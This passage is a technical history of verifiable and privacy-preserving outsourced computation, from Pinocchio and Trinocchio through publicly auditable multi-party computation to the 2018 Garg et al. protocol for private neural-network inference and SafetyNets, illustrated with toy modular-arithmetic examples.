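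In the 2016 journal version of *Pinocchio*, Parno and colleagues compared their system with a 2013 protocol by Justin Thaler, who had adapted the approach of Goldwasser and colleagues to matrix multiplication alone. Pinocchio's check was faster, but of all the systems they compared, only Thaler's was practical for the server. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum over one index, so a single sum-check over the bits of that index can verify the whole product, taking seven rounds for 110 × 110 matrices. To support general computations, Pinocchio needs a cryptographic operation for nearly every gate, while sum-check needs only ordinary field arithmetic.

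### The server still sees the input

Pinocchio lets the server prove that an output is correct without revealing a private input of its own, such as the weights of a model it does not want to publish. The server adds random multiples of the divisor, (x − 1)(x − 2) in the example, to V, W and Y, which hides the values and leaves the division exact. In the polynomial test, this added about 0.1% to the proving time. With this step, Pinocchio is a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof of knowledge that needs no interaction and takes little computation to check.

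None of this protects the client's data, because the server needs the value of every wire to make the proof, including the wires that carry the client's input. *Trinocchio* (Schoenmakers, Veeningen and de Vreede, 2015) points out that Pinocchio and the other efficient systems of the time all made the client disclose its input to the server, and it addresses the problem by dividing the server's work among three or more machines. The scheme of Gennaro and colleagues did hide the input, but only through encryption too slow to use. In 2013 the two health centres could have bought a drug-use prediction with a proof that no operator could forge, but they would have had to show the operator the patient's questionnaire and drug record.

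## Correct answers when every server is corrupt, 2014 to 2016

Secret sharing hid the health centres' data but let colluding operators forge the prediction. Pinocchio prevented the forgery, but the operator could see the data. In *Privacy-Preserving Outsourcing by Distributed Verifiable Computation*, a talk in Aarhus, Veeningen (2016) looked for a way to combine the two, asking of the servers, which he calls workers: "Can we achieve correctness even if all workers are corrupted?" He proposed that the servers use shares to compute both the result and a proof that it is correct. The client combines the shares and checks the proof. The data is as private as the multi-party protocol makes it, and correctness does not depend on the servers' honesty.

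Election researchers had wanted this guarantee for much longer. Voters want secret ballots and a correct count, but they may not trust any of the officials counting the votes. Josh Cohen and Michael Fischer published a verifiable election scheme in 1985. Baum, Damgård and Orlandi (2014), in *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation*, extended the guarantee to general computations, with voting and auctions as their main examples. They changed SPDZ, the protocol with shared tags, so that anyone with a record of the computation can check the output, even if they took no part and every server is corrupt.

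### Commitments that follow the shares

The record is kept on a public board that everyone can read and add to but nobody can alter. A blockchain can serve as one. *Enigma* (Zyskind, Nathan and Pentland, 2015) describes how the scheme of Baum and colleagues represents a secret value s. The servers hold tagged shares of s and of a random number r, and the board holds the commitment g^s·h^r, where g and h are public elements of a group, chosen so that nobody knows which power of g equals h. Torben Pedersen devised this kind of commitment in 1991.

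For secrets modulo 101, a toy version can use g = 64 and h = 122 and multiply modulo 607. Both numbers raised to the 101st power give 1, so exponents behave like numbers modulo 101. Suppose the first health centre has the value 7 and the random number 4, and the second has the value 5 and the random number 6. The board then shows 64^7 × 122^4 = 348 and 64^5 × 122^6 = 162.

The neuron from the first example computes 3 × 7 + 2 × 5 = 31. The servers compute shares of this sum as before, and do the same with the random numbers to get 3 × 4 + 2 × 6 = 24. They don't compute on the commitments. An auditor, who may be anyone, does that by taking the commitments from the board and computing 348^3 × 162^2 = 532. Multiplying commitments adds their exponents, so 532 must be a commitment to the neuron's sum. When the servers publish 31 and 24, the auditor confirms that 64^31 × 122^24 is also 532. If they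 publish 34 and 24, the auditor gets 537 and rejects the result.

Multiplying two secrets uses up a triple a, b, c, whose members also have commitments on the board. The servers publish d = x − a and e = y − b, along with the matching random numbers. The auditor checks d against the commitment to x divided by the commitment to a, and checks e in the same way. Writing C for a commitment, the auditor then computes

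C(xy) = C(c) · C(b)^d · C(a)^e · g^(d·e),

which is the earlier formula for the product moved into the exponent. Gate by gate, the auditor arrives at a commitment to the output and compares it with the output that the servers announced.

Clients' inputs need commitments too. In Baum and colleagues' method, as described in *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, 2022), the servers privately reveal a random mask to the client, and the client publishes its input minus the mask. For example, in arithmetic modulo 101, a client with input 7 and mask 50 publishes 58. Anyone can then multiply the mask's commitment by g^58 to get a commitment to 7.

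Baum and colleagues estimate that the main computation takes about twice as much work as SPDZ's. But the commitments, like SPDZ's tags, cannot show that a triple was correct to begin with, so the preparatory phase must include zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check.

The auditor can tell that something is wrong but not which server is responsible, because each commitment covers a whole value. Rivinius and colleagues instead put a commitment to each server's share on the board, which lets outsiders identify who cheated even when every server is malicious.

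In 2015 Berry Schoenmakers and Veeningen achieved a similar guarantee, which they called universal verifiability. They started from a 2001 protocol by Ronald Cramer, Ivan Damgård and Jesper Buus Nielsen, in which the servers compute on encrypted values, split the decryption key among themselves, and prove to each other at each step that they acted correctly. Schoenmakers and Veeningen used the Fiat–Shamir transform so that outsiders could check those proofs too. They also had the servers merge their proofs. Each server commits to its opening message, the servers combine the messages and hash the result to get one challenge, and they add up their replies. The auditor sees one proof for each multiplication, however many servers took part.

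In both schemes the auditor has to go through every multiplication. The survey *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) notes that definitions of publicly verifiable multi-party computation, unlike those of verifiable computation, do not require verification to be efficient. The extra work hardly matters for a small election, but a client who hires servers to run a large neural network would have to do about as much work as the servers to check the result.

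### How a wrong answer could pass

The argument for correctness does not assume that any server is honest. Let x be the client's input, c the commitment to it, f the function and y the answer that the client accepts. The proof supports the statement that the servers know some x′ and a random number that together open c, and that f(x′) = y.

Suppose the answer is wrong, so that y differs from f(x). One possibility is that the servers know no such x′. Then the client has accepted a proof of a false statement, which happens with probability at most ε₁, the soundness error. Otherwise they do know one. Since f(x′) = y and f(x) is something else, x′ cannot be x, so c opens to two different inputs. The binding property limits the probability of this to some ε₂. Therefore

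probability of accepting a wrong answer ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

If each is 2^−100, the total is 2^−99. The argument treats all the servers as one cheating prover, so they gain nothing by colluding.

The servers must prove that they *know* an opening, because proving that one exists would be useless. In the toy group, 532 opens to 31 with the random number 24, but it also opens to 34 with the random number 90. It opens to each of the 101 possible values with some random number, which is why it hides the value, so a proof that an opening to 34 exists would be valid but protect nobody. Hash commitments have the same problem. There are far more possible inputs than hash values, so any given hash almost certainly has openings to many different inputs, though nobody can feasibly find them.

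A proof of knowledge rules this out, because one could in principle extract the secret from anyone who can produce such a proof. Suppose a prover wants to show that he knows the 7 in a public value g^7. He picks a random number, say 40, and sends g^40. The client replies with a challenge, and he must answer with 40 plus 7 times the challenge, modulo 101, which the client can check against the two powers of g. If the challenge is 3, the answer is 61, and if it is 10, the answer is 110, which is 9 modulo 101. Anyone who could rewind the prover and get both answers could compute (61 − 9)/(3 − 10) = 7 modulo 101. So a prover who can answer most challenges must know the 7. A real client sees only one answer, in which the random 40 masks the 7. In the argument above, extraction produces an actual x′, which breaks the commitment when combined with the client's own x.

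The bound depends on conditions outside the proof. The client must run the check honestly on a working device, because a corrupted phone can display "accepted" for any answer. The commitments on the board must also be the real ones, fixed before the servers compute. If the operators could replace the commitment to 348 with a commitment to another value, they could give a valid proof for the wrong data. Zyskind and colleagues keep their board on a blockchain, and they accept that their scheme is only as secure as that blockchain.

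Both probabilities also depend on some problem being hard to compute. In the toy group, h is the 78th power of g, and anyone who knows the exponent 78 can open any commitment to any value, which is how to find the 90 above. In a group of about 2^256 elements, nobody can feasibly search for the exponent, but whoever picked g and h might have chosen them in a way that reveals it to them. *Efficient, UC-secure and Publicly Auditable MPC from OLE & VOLE-in-the-head* (Baum and Zok, 2026) avoids this problem by using commitments whose security depends only on a hash function, treated as perfectly random.

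### What colluding servers still learn

Nothing on the board stops the operators from pooling their shares, so they can read the patient's data while producing a correct answer with a valid proof. A better proof would not prevent this, because servers that share everything amount to one machine that has all the data. A single machine needs something like fully homomorphic encryption to compute on data it cannot read.

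Kanjalkar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service with succinct verification and universal setup*, describe auditability as a form of graceful degradation. Every multi-party protocol tolerates some number of corrupt servers, and auditability determines what survives when the real number is higher:

| Protocol | Corruption within the limit | Corruption beyond the limit |
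|---|---|---|
| Security with abort | Privacy, correctness | Nothing |
| Security with abort, auditable | Privacy, correctness | Correctness |
| Guaranteed delivery | Privacy, correctness, delivery | Nothing |
| Guaranteed delivery, auditable | Privacy, correctness, delivery | Correctness |

Schoenmakers and colleagues formalized the bottom-right entry as correct function evaluation. As in security with abort, an imaginary trusted party computes the result, but here it then gives every input to the adversary. The adversary decides which honest clients receive their output, so each gets either the right answer or none. The adversary must still submit the corrupt clients' inputs before it sees the honest ones, so a corrupt bidder in an auction cannot wait to see the other bids.

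### Splitting a Pinocchio proof among three servers

Veeningen attributed the slow audits to the design of the earlier protocols, which started with multi-party computation and attached evidence to each step. Trinocchio, which he developed with Schoenmakers and Niels de Vreede, instead starts with Pinocchio's short proof and splits the work of producing it among three servers.

The servers use a form of secret sharing that Adi Shamir invented in 1979, in which any two of the three servers can recover a secret and one alone learns nothing about it. To share 7, the client picks a random slope, say 10, and gives the servers the values of the line 7 + 10x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 17, 27 and 37. It shares 5 the same way with slope 20, which gives 25, 45 and 65. To multiply the two secrets, each server multiplies its own two shares modulo 101, and the results are 21, 3 and 82. These lie on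 a parabola whose value at x = 0 is 7 × 5. Three points determine a parabola, so that value can be calculated from the three products as 3 × 21 − 3 × 3 + 82 = 136, which is 35 modulo 101.

So the servers can multiply without exchanging messages, but recovering the product now takes all three of them. Before multiplying that product by something else, they must exchange messages to turn the parabola back into a line.

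Pinocchio suits this arithmetic well because the servers can build the proof without communicating further after they compute the function. They first compute the function on shares, which leaves them with a share of the value on every wire of the circuit. Seven of the eight proof elements are weighted sums of wire values, hidden in the exponents of published curve points, and each server can compute its share of a weighted sum alone. The remaining element hides the quotient of V·W − Y by a public polynomial. Computing it takes one multiplication of secret values at each of many points, but the servers need not communicate after multiplying, because the client will receive all three shares. The client combines the shares of the eight elements and runs the ordinary Pinocchio check.

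Schoenmakers and colleagues tested the system on Amazon machines in Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo. They took two of Pinocchio's own test programs, both polynomials in five variables:

| Degree | Multiplications | One server, no privacy | Each of three servers: function | Each of three servers: proof | Each of three servers: total | Client's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 203,428 | 2,102 s | 96 s | 2,092 s | 2,187 s | 0.04 s |
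| 10 | 571,046 | 6,458 s | 275 s | 6,427 s | 6,702 s | 0.05 s |

Privacy adds about 4% to each server's time, although the client must now pay for three servers. For the larger polynomial, the proof takes nearly two hours, over twenty times as long as the secret-shared computation. Much of that time is due to the code, which Schoenmakers and colleagues found eight to nine times slower than the original Pinocchio. But Parno and colleagues evaluated the same polynomial directly in 12.9 milliseconds, about a quarter of the time the client takes here to check the proof, so a client with nothing else to compute would finish sooner by evaluating the polynomial itself.

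The answer is correct whatever the three servers do, provided that whoever made the keys did so honestly and that three assumptions of the same kind as Pinocchio's hold. As with Pinocchio, a lone client can make its own keys, but two health centres that distrust each other have no obvious choice for who should make theirs. If the centres make the keys jointly, they could still forge proofs together.

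Privacy holds against one passive server. With a single client it also holds against one malicious server, as long as the servers never find out whether the client accepted the proof. An operator who can find out can tamper with the proof and learn one bit about the input from whether the client accepts it.

With several clients, each one posts proof elements that fix its own input, and the servers check that the shares they received match. To prevent copying, the clients first post commitments to these elements and reveal the elements only after every client has committed. But here the servers post the finished proof on the board, where every client and any malicious server can see it. Schoenmakers and colleagues left privacy against such a server to future work.

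### Checking the answer instead of the computation

De Hoogh, Schoenmakers and Veeningen, in *Certificate Validation in Secure Computation and Its Use in Verifiable Linear Programming*, found that the audits of 2014 and 2015 took too much computation for realistic problems, because they need proofs about computationally heavy kinds of encryption at every step. Some answers are much easier to check than to find, so they instead let the servers compute with a fast protocol that has only passive security, and prove only that the result satisfies a condition that a correct result must meet. The servers also output a certificate, which is extra data that makes the condition easy to test.

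Linear programming, which companies use to plan supply chains and balance financial risks, shows how much this can save. The task is to minimise a weighted sum of variables subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. In an example that de Hoogh and colleagues give, the variables cannot be negative, and the task is to minimise −10x₁ + 3x₂ − 4x₃ subject to

x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ ≤ 2 and x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ ≤ 1.

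The usual method, the simplex algorithm, moves from one candidate solution to a better one until it finds no improvement. Each move takes several comparisons and a round of elimination, which are slow on secret-shared data. Here it ends at x₁ = 4/3, x₂ = 1/3 and x₃ = 0, where the sum is −37/3.

Anyone can see that this point meets the constraints, but it is less obvious that no other point does better. The certificate consists of two multipliers, 7/3 for the first constraint and 23/3 for the second. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding them gives

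10x₁ − 3x₂ + (53/3)x₃ ≤ 37/3.

Because x₃ is not negative, 10x₁ − 3x₂ + 4x₃ is no larger than the left-hand side, so it is at most 37/3. Reversing the signs shows that −10x₁ + 3x₂ − 4x₃ is at least −37/3 at every permitted point. The simplex algorithm produces the multipliers as a by-product, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation, and checking it takes the same few steps however many moves the algorithm made.

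To prove these facts without revealing the numbers, the servers first multiply everything by 3 to clear the fractions. Each inequality then becomes a claim that a whole number is not negative. For x₃, that number is 53 − 3 × 4 = 41. A finite field has no negative numbers, so the servers write 41 in binary as 32 + 8 + 1 and prove that each digit b satisfies b(1 − b) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do. This leaves additions and multiplications on encrypted values, which the servers prove correct with the merged proofs from the 2015 protocol.

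De Hoogh and colleagues ran this on three machines from different cloud companies, in Ireland, Virginia and Taiwan. For one problem with a 48 × 70 table of constraints, the computation and proof took about 35 minutes and the check took 3.7 minutes. They estimated that SPDZ's preparatory phase alone would take at least 13 hours for the same problem. On their largest problem, making the proof took less than a quarter as long as finding the solution.

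SPDZ takes hours, but it keeps the inputs private as long as one server is honest, while the certificate scheme loses privacy if two of the three servers collude or any one deviates from the protocol. The certificate scheme guarantees correctness in every case, but only in the sense that the answer meets the condition. If a problem has several best solutions, malicious servers can choose which one to return, just as a program that finds square roots could return −2 for 4.

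The method also needs a condition for correctness that is simpler than the computation. An optimisation problem has one, but the correct prediction from a neural network is whatever the network computes. A proof therefore has to follow the network's operations, although some of them, such as matrix products, can be checked with little computation.

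## The 2018 protocol for learned models

A client cannot quickly check a neural network's prediction directly, so it needs evidence about the computation that produced it. In December 2018 Garg and colleagues proposed a way to add such evidence to private inference, using the health centres' drug-use network as their test case. Two hired servers compute the prediction from shares. As long as one of them is honest, the data stays private and any result that arrives is correct. If both servers collude, they can read the data but still cannot make the clients accept a wrong prediction.

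This combination was new for machine learning, but in cryptography Baum and colleagues had already offered it in 2014, and Trinocchio did so soon after. Garg and colleagues cite neither. They considered having the servers compute a general zkSNARK alongside the result, as Trinocchio does, but rejected this because making such a proof takes too much computation. Trinocchio's slow proofs support their reasoning.

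### The two definitions side by side

Both guarantees compare a real run of the protocol with an imaginary one in which a trusted party does the computing. An outside program, called the environment, chooses every client's input. At the end it sees what the honest parties received and whatever the adversary reports, and it outputs one bit, which one can read as its guess about which kind of run it saw. In the imaginary run a simulator takes the adversary's place and tries to produce an equally convincing report. A protocol is secure if every feasible adversary has a simulator such that, for every environment,

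|Pr[real run gives 1] − Pr[imaginary run gives 1]| ≤ μ(κ) + 2^−s.

Here μ(κ) is negligible in the key length κ, and 2^−s accounts for attacks that succeed by chance. The adversary chooses which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts, and in each round it may read the honest parties' messages before sending its own.

| | Security with abort | Verifiable computation |
|---|---|---|
| Parties the adversary may control | All but one client, all but one server | All but one client, every server |
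| Inputs the simulator knows | Those of corrupt clients | Those of all clients |
| Inputs it submits for corrupt clients | Any it likes | Any it likes |
| Who computes the result | The trusted party | The trusted party |
| Who decides on delivery | The simulator, after seeing the result | The simulator, after seeing the result |

The definitions differ only in who may be corrupt and what the simulator is given, and the second difference is enough to remove privacy. Suppose the environment picks the patient's questionnaire value at random from 0 to 100, and the network outputs only "user" or "non-user". Colluding operators can add their two shares and always report the correct value. A simulator given only the prediction would be right at most 2 times in 101, so the environment could easily tell the runs apart. No protocol of this kind can therefore have security with abort against both operators.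 A simulator given the inputs can also report the correct value, so this difference between the runs disappears.

Correctness still holds because the environment also sees what the honest clients receive, and it can output 1 whenever a client accepts a wrong prediction. Clients never accept wrong predictions in the imaginary run, so they can do so in the real run only with negligible probability. Both definitions allow refusal.

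As a side effect, a corrupt client may choose its input after reading everyone else's, because the simulator knows every input before it submits those of the corrupt clients. Schoenmakers and colleagues had ruled this out by making the adversary submit its inputs first. The difference matters most when the weights are private. A model owner who colludes with both operators could read a patient's record, pick weights that label this patient a drug user, and have the servers compute that prediction faithfully. The prediction would still be correct under the definition. Requiring the owner to publish a commitment to the weights before any client sends data would prevent this, but the definition does not include that requirement.

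The definition also lets the adversary see the result, even if it controls only one server. *A Framework for Outsourcing of Secure Computation*, by Jakobsen, Nielsen and Orlandi, gives a method for keeping the prediction from a single curious operator. The client supplies a random number as an extra input, and the servers add it to the prediction and reveal only the sum. Only the client can then subtract the random number to recover the prediction.

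Finally, the protocol does not require checking to take less work than computing, although Gennaro and colleagues had made this part of verifiable computation. The omission is less serious than it looks because neither health centre could run the network alone. Each lacks the other's data, so they can learn something from even a slow check that they could not find out themselves.

### Many virtual servers run by two real ones

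Four of the six authors (Carmit Hazay, Yuval Ishai, Antonio Marcedone and Muthuramakrishnan Venkitasubramaniam) had already written a two-party protocol that is secure if one party is honest. It uses a 2008 method by Ishai, Manoj Prabhakaran and Amit Sahai for combining two weaker protocols. The outer protocol is secure against malicious servers, but only if most of its servers are honest. The inner protocol needs no honest majority but is secure only against a passive adversary.

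The two hired servers simulate the outer protocol among a large number of virtual servers, which exist only as data. Each hired server holds one additive share of everything a virtual server would hold, and the two use the inner protocol to do the virtual server's arithmetic.

It would be wasteful to give every virtual server a separate share of every number, so the protocol packs a block of numbers into one polynomial, a technique from a 1992 paper by Matthew Franklin and Moti Yung. Take the neuron with inputs 7 and 5, make its weights 3 and 2 secret, and work modulo 101. The polynomial p(x) = 7 + 12x + 10x² equals 7 at x = 0 and 5 at x = −1, so it carries both inputs. In the same way, q(x) = 3 + 21x + 20x² carries both weights. Five virtual servers hold the values of the two polynomials at x = 1 to 5:

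| Virtual server | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the inputs, p | 29 | 71 | 32 | 13 | 14 |
| Share of the weights, q | 44 | 24 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Product | 64 | 88 | 95 | 39 | 28 |

The virtual servers' products lie on p·q, which equals 7 × 3 = 21 at x = 0 and 5 × 2 = 10 at x = −1. Each virtual server has multiplied only once, and p·q contains both of the neuron's products. One share reveals nothing about the inputs, because the protocol picks p at random from the 101 quadratics that pass through 7 and 5.

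The two hired servers must multiply the virtual server's shares without either of them knowing those shares. Suppose the shares are 29 and 44, with server 1 holding 20 and 30 and server 2 holding 9 and 14. Each server can multiply its own two pieces, which leaves the cross terms 20 × 14 and 9 × 30. They compute these with oblivious linear evaluation (OLE). In an OLE, one party enters a and b, the other enters x, and the second party learns ax + b and nothing more. To get 20 × 14, server 1 enters 20 and a random 50, and server 2 enters 14 and receives 330, which is 27 modulo 101. Server 1 keeps −50, which is 51 modulo 101. The numbers 27 and 51 are shares of 78, which is 20 × 14 modulo 101. Each virtual multiplication takes two OLEs. Any OLE protocol with passive security will work, so a faster one would speed up the system.

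The product p·q has degree 4, so, as in Trinocchio, the servers must bring the degree back down before they multiply again. They move the results onto a fresh quadratic. This is easy because the hidden values are weighted sums of the products with public weights. For x = 0 the sum is

5 × 64 − 10 × 88 + 10 × 95 − 5 × 39 + 28 = 223,

which is 21 modulo 101. Each hired server can apply the weights to its own pieces and mix in randomness before dealing out new shares. The same step rearranges values into blocks for the next layer.

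### Tests and watchlists

After the last layer, the virtual servers in Garg and colleagues' protocol run three tests. The degree test checks that the shares of each block lie on a polynomial of the permitted degree. In the example, any three shares determine the quadratic, and the other two must lie on it. The permutation test checks that each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, in the right places. The equality test checks that moving a block onto a fresh polynomial left its hidden values unchanged. Each test checks all the blocks at once by combining them with random numbers that nobody knew in advance, much as Freivalds' test combines the entries of a matrix. The servers also mix in random blocks so that the announced combination reveals nothing about the data.

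The inner protocol does not stop a hired server from cheating while it simulates the virtual servers. So each hired server keeps a secret watchlist of t virtual servers. Each hired server makes one key per virtual server, and the other obtains t of these keys by oblivious transfer, which lets it choose which keys to receive without revealing the choice. Each hired server must then encrypt its messages and random choices for every virtual server under that virtual server's key and send them to the other. The other decrypts those for the virtual servers on its watchlist, repeats the arithmetic, and stops the protocol if anything differs.

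With n virtual servers, blocks of w values, a field F and σ repetitions of the tests, a malicious hired server escapes with probability at most

(e + 2)/|F|^σ + (1 − e/n)^t + ((3e + 2w + 2t)/n)^t,

where e is the number of malicious virtual servers that the outer protocol tolerates. A cheat who tampers with e or fewer achieves nothing, and one who tampers with more avoids a watchlist of t with probability at most (1 − e/n)^t. The term with 3e in it covers a cheat who announces a false polynomial in one of the tests, which can match the honest data at some of the virtual servers, and is lucky enough that the watcher looks only at those. The remaining term is the chance that the random numbers in the tests happen to hide an error.

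For example, with n = 2,048, e = 256, t = 214, w = 298 and a 60-bit prime, the total is about 2^−40, or one in a trillion. The servers do 2,048 share multiplications to get 298 real ones, which takes about 14 OLEs per real multiplication. With many more virtual servers, w can approach half of n, and this falls towards four OLEs. But such large blocks help only if the circuit has enough multiplications to fill them, and this network squares only 20 numbers per layer.

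### A proof made from opened views

Watchlists fail when the operators collude, because each can tell the other which virtual servers it is watching, so someone else has to do the watching. In 2007 Ishai, Eyal Kushilevitz, Rafail Ostrovsky and Amit Sahai showed how to turn a multi-party protocol into a zero-knowledge proof. One prover simulates all the parties and commits to each one's view, meaning its inputs, random choices and every message it received. A verifier picks a few parties at random, the prover opens their views, and the verifier checks that each opened party followed the protocol and that the views agree with one another.

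Garg and colleagues noticed that their two servers produce such views as a by-product, one for each virtual server. The clients can therefore accept an opened random subset of these views as the proof of correctness.

Suppose the colluding operators want the neuron's products to be 24 and 10 instead of 21 and 10, and that there are 99 virtual servers instead of five. They have already committed to shares of the true inputs and weights. They need a polynomial of degree at most 4 that equals 24 at x = 0, and such a polynomial can agree with the true p·q at no more than four points. At least 95 of the 99 virtual servers therefore hold shares whose product contradicts the announcement. A client who opens a single view at random catches the lie with probability at least 95/99, or 96%, and the two shares it sees reveal nothing about the inputs or weights. (In the full tests, masks also keep the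 announced polynomial from revealing the products.)

A proof needs a lower chance of undetected cheating than a watchlist does. A server caught by a watchlist cannot try again, so a 2^−40 chance of escaping detection is small enough. In a non-interactive proof, a hash of the commitments chooses which views to open. As with any Fiat–Shamir proof, the operators can therefore retry in private, and a trillion attempts are feasible. With e still an eighth of n, the servers would have to open about 665 views to reduce the chance of missing every tampered view to 2^−128. They would also need more virtual servers so that the opened views still revealed nothing.

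The proof is longer than Pinocchio's 288 bytes and grows with the network, because each opened view contains a share of every block. The client's work also grows, because the permutation test has a public constraint for every value passed between layers, and whoever checks the proof must combine all of these constraints. Garg and colleagues call the proof a zkSNARK and describe its overhead as minimal, which is plausible for the servers but less so for the clients.

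### Holding the servers to the clients' data

The basic protocol's proof does not show that the servers used the clients' real inputs. Colluding operators could invent a patient, run the network correctly on the invented record, and open any views the clients asked for. Garg and colleagues therefore have each client publish a hash of its input, and the servers prove that the inputs they used match the published hashes. A wrong answer can then pass only if the proof's soundness fails or somebody breaks the hash, as in the auditable protocols of 2014 to 2016. If the weights are private, their owner publishes a hash of them as well.

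Proving these hashes may take a lot of computation. A conventional hash function such as SHA-256 operates on bits, so each hash takes tens of thousands of multiplications in an arithmetic circuit, while the network needs about 40 squarings when its weights are public. A hash designed for field arithmetic would need far fewer multiplications. Garg and colleagues do not choose one, and they leave the complete protocol and its security analysis to a full version of the paper.

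Earlier systems protected clients' inputs more efficiently, but only when fewer than half of the servers cheated. Even with SPDZ, a server can alter a client's input, because the tags protect a value only once it is inside the computation. For example, a client might split 7 into 60 and 48, which add to 7 modulo 101, and send one piece to each of two servers, which then enter the pieces as their own inputs. If server 2 enters 51 instead of 48, SPDZ will tag and protect the number 10.

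*EPIC* (Makri, Rotaru and colleagues, 2019) presents a private image classifier built on SPDZ that deals with this. Its input step comes from *Confidential Benchmarking based on Multiparty Computation* (Damgård, Damgård and colleagues, 2015), which describes a system that lets Danish banks compare their customers with a consultancy's confidential data. Garg and colleagues describe the safeguard as an authentication code. Each client sends shares of a key and a tag along with its input. The servers then compute the prediction and a flag, which is a random combination of the differences between the tags received and the tags the inputs should have.

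Jakobsen and colleagues show that this needs little interaction. The client picks a random key, say 40, and computes the tag 40 × 7 = 280, which is 78 modulo 101. It splits the input, key and tag between the servers. Once both servers have entered their shares, they can no longer change them, so they can reveal the key and test whether the tag minus 40 times the input is zero. With the altered input of 10, the result is 78 − 400 = −322, which is 82 modulo 101, so the servers stop. As with SPDZ's own tags, server 2 could have escaped detection only by guessing the key in advance. Because the key is public by the time of the test, the servers can multiply by it without interacting. They need only one secret multiplication for all the clients, by a random number that hides the size of any discrepancy.

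Colluding operators can defeat this check as easily as they defeat SPDZ's tags, and they also calculate the flag themselves. Jakobsen and colleagues noted that combining their method with the 2014 auditable protocol could give a form of correctness even when the operators collude. A published hash works where a shared key fails because it has no secret for the operators to steal. Even if they know everything about the hash, they can still be unable to find another input that matches it.

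In EPIC, the owner of an image runs a public network, Inception-v3, on its own computer and secret-shares only the 2,048 numbers the network produces. The servers compute one weighted sum per class and pick the largest. Classifying an image into one of ten classes took 0.37 seconds and 24 megabytes on a local network. Garg and colleagues object that the public network cannot be trained for the task at hand, which limits accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, EPIC reached 88.8%, while the best ordinary network of the time reached 97.14%. But Gazelle, the leading private neural network, reached only 81.61%, so the restriction was reasonable in 2018. The more serious drawback is that the image's owner does most of the computing, which is a problem for organisations that want to use servers because they lack suitable hardware.

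### What a dishonest operator can achieve

The consequences for the health centres depend on who colludes and which version of the protocol the centres use. Where an entry mentions detection, there is a tiny probability that detection fails.

| Attempt | One honest server | Both servers collude, basic protocol | Both servers collude, hashes and proof added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a client's input | The client's tag exposes it and the honest server stops | Clients accept a wrong prediction | The input does not match the client's hash, so clients reject |
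| Alter a weight | A tag exposes a change to a private weight, the tests and watchlists a change to a public one | Clients accept a wrong prediction | The proof does not fit the owner's hash or the public network, so clients reject |
| Miscalculate | The tests and watchlists expose it and the honest server stops | Clients accept a wrong prediction | The opened views contradict one another, so clients reject |
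| Refuse to answer | No prediction; the data stays private | No prediction; the operators have the data | No prediction; the operators have the data |

The proof does not stop the server operators from reading the data. One honest server prevents this, but if no server is honest, the operators can read the data in either version without leaving a trace.

### The experiment

Garg and colleagues built and timed only the basic protocol, and they left the version with hashes and a proof as future work. They had trained the network of two 20-neuron layers on 80% of the 1,885 people's records, and they ran it between two large Amazon machines in Ohio and Virginia:

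| Model | Time, including preparation | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights, one patient | 3.7 s | 17.89 MB |
| Public weights, per patient in large batches | About 1 s | About 4 MB |
| Private weights, one patient | 259 s | 3 GB |

Hiding the weights made the computation 70 times slower and increased the traffic nearly 170-fold. Batches help because they fill the blocks. With the parameters in the example above, one patient's layer would occupy 20 of the 298 places in a block, and 14 patients would nearly fill it.

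These figures are for security with abort. We can't tell from them how long the servers would take to make a proof, how large the proof would be, or how long a clinic would take to check it.

The network itself is a weak test of the idea. Its accuracy was 85.94%, so it classified about ten more of the 377 test patients correctly than the centre that has only the drug records. With ReLU, that centre scored 83.82% and the lead was only seven patients. Sampling error on a test set of this size is about 1.8 percentage points, so a different split of the data could have erased the advantage.

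Larger networks would also be limited by the arithmetic, because the protocol can add, multiply and rearrange numbers but cannot round them. If inputs and weights have five fractional bits each, a weighted sum has ten and its square has 20. The next layer's weights bring that to 25, and squaring again makes it 50, which still fits in a 60-bit prime field. A third squared layer would need 110. A deep network therefore needs either a much larger field or a way to round secret numbers, and rounding, like comparison, is awkward to express as additions and multiplications.

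### What followed

The basic protocol outlasted the enhanced one. *Leviosa*, by Hazay, Marcedone and colleagues, presented it in November 2019 with fuller benchmarks. On large circuits that are not too narrow, it needs roughly four passively secure OLEs per multiplication, while its predecessor TinyOLE needed 44 OLEs of a particular kind. Garg and colleagues had put its advantage over TinyOLE and Overdrive, the fastest version of SPDZ's preparatory phase, at more than fifteenfold in both computation and communication. *Leviosa* reports a smaller advantage over Overdrive, running five times faster with a quarter of the communication on wide circuits, such as one function applied to many inputs.

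Hazay and colleagues also built a system for outsourced neural-network classification, which they call the first such system secure against malicious parties. In their abstract, they do not mention correctness when both servers collude.

Other researchers also pursued both privacy and correctness. *Secure and Verifiable Inference in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presents SecureDL, a protocol for a client who worries that a service provider may violate its privacy and return wrong results from a tampered model. A year before the 2018 protocol, Garg and Ghodsi had worked on correctness without privacy. Their system SafetyNets, developed with Tianyu Gu, lets a single server that sees the input prove that it ran a neural network correctly.

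## Proofs for neural networks, 2017 to 2025

A client that is willing to reveal its data needs only one server and a proof that the server ran the right network. Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) built *SafetyNets*, which they believed was the first system of this kind for neural networks. They worried, among other things, that a lazy cloud company might run a small, cheap model and pass off its answers as those of a larger one.

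### SafetyNets

SafetyNets applies the layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues to networks that only add and multiply. Every activation therefore squares its input, and pooling layers, which shrink an image by merging neighbouring values, add the values instead of keeping the largest. Softmax, the last step in many networks, turns scores into probabilities and does not fit this arithmetic, so the server sends the scores and the client applies softmax itself.

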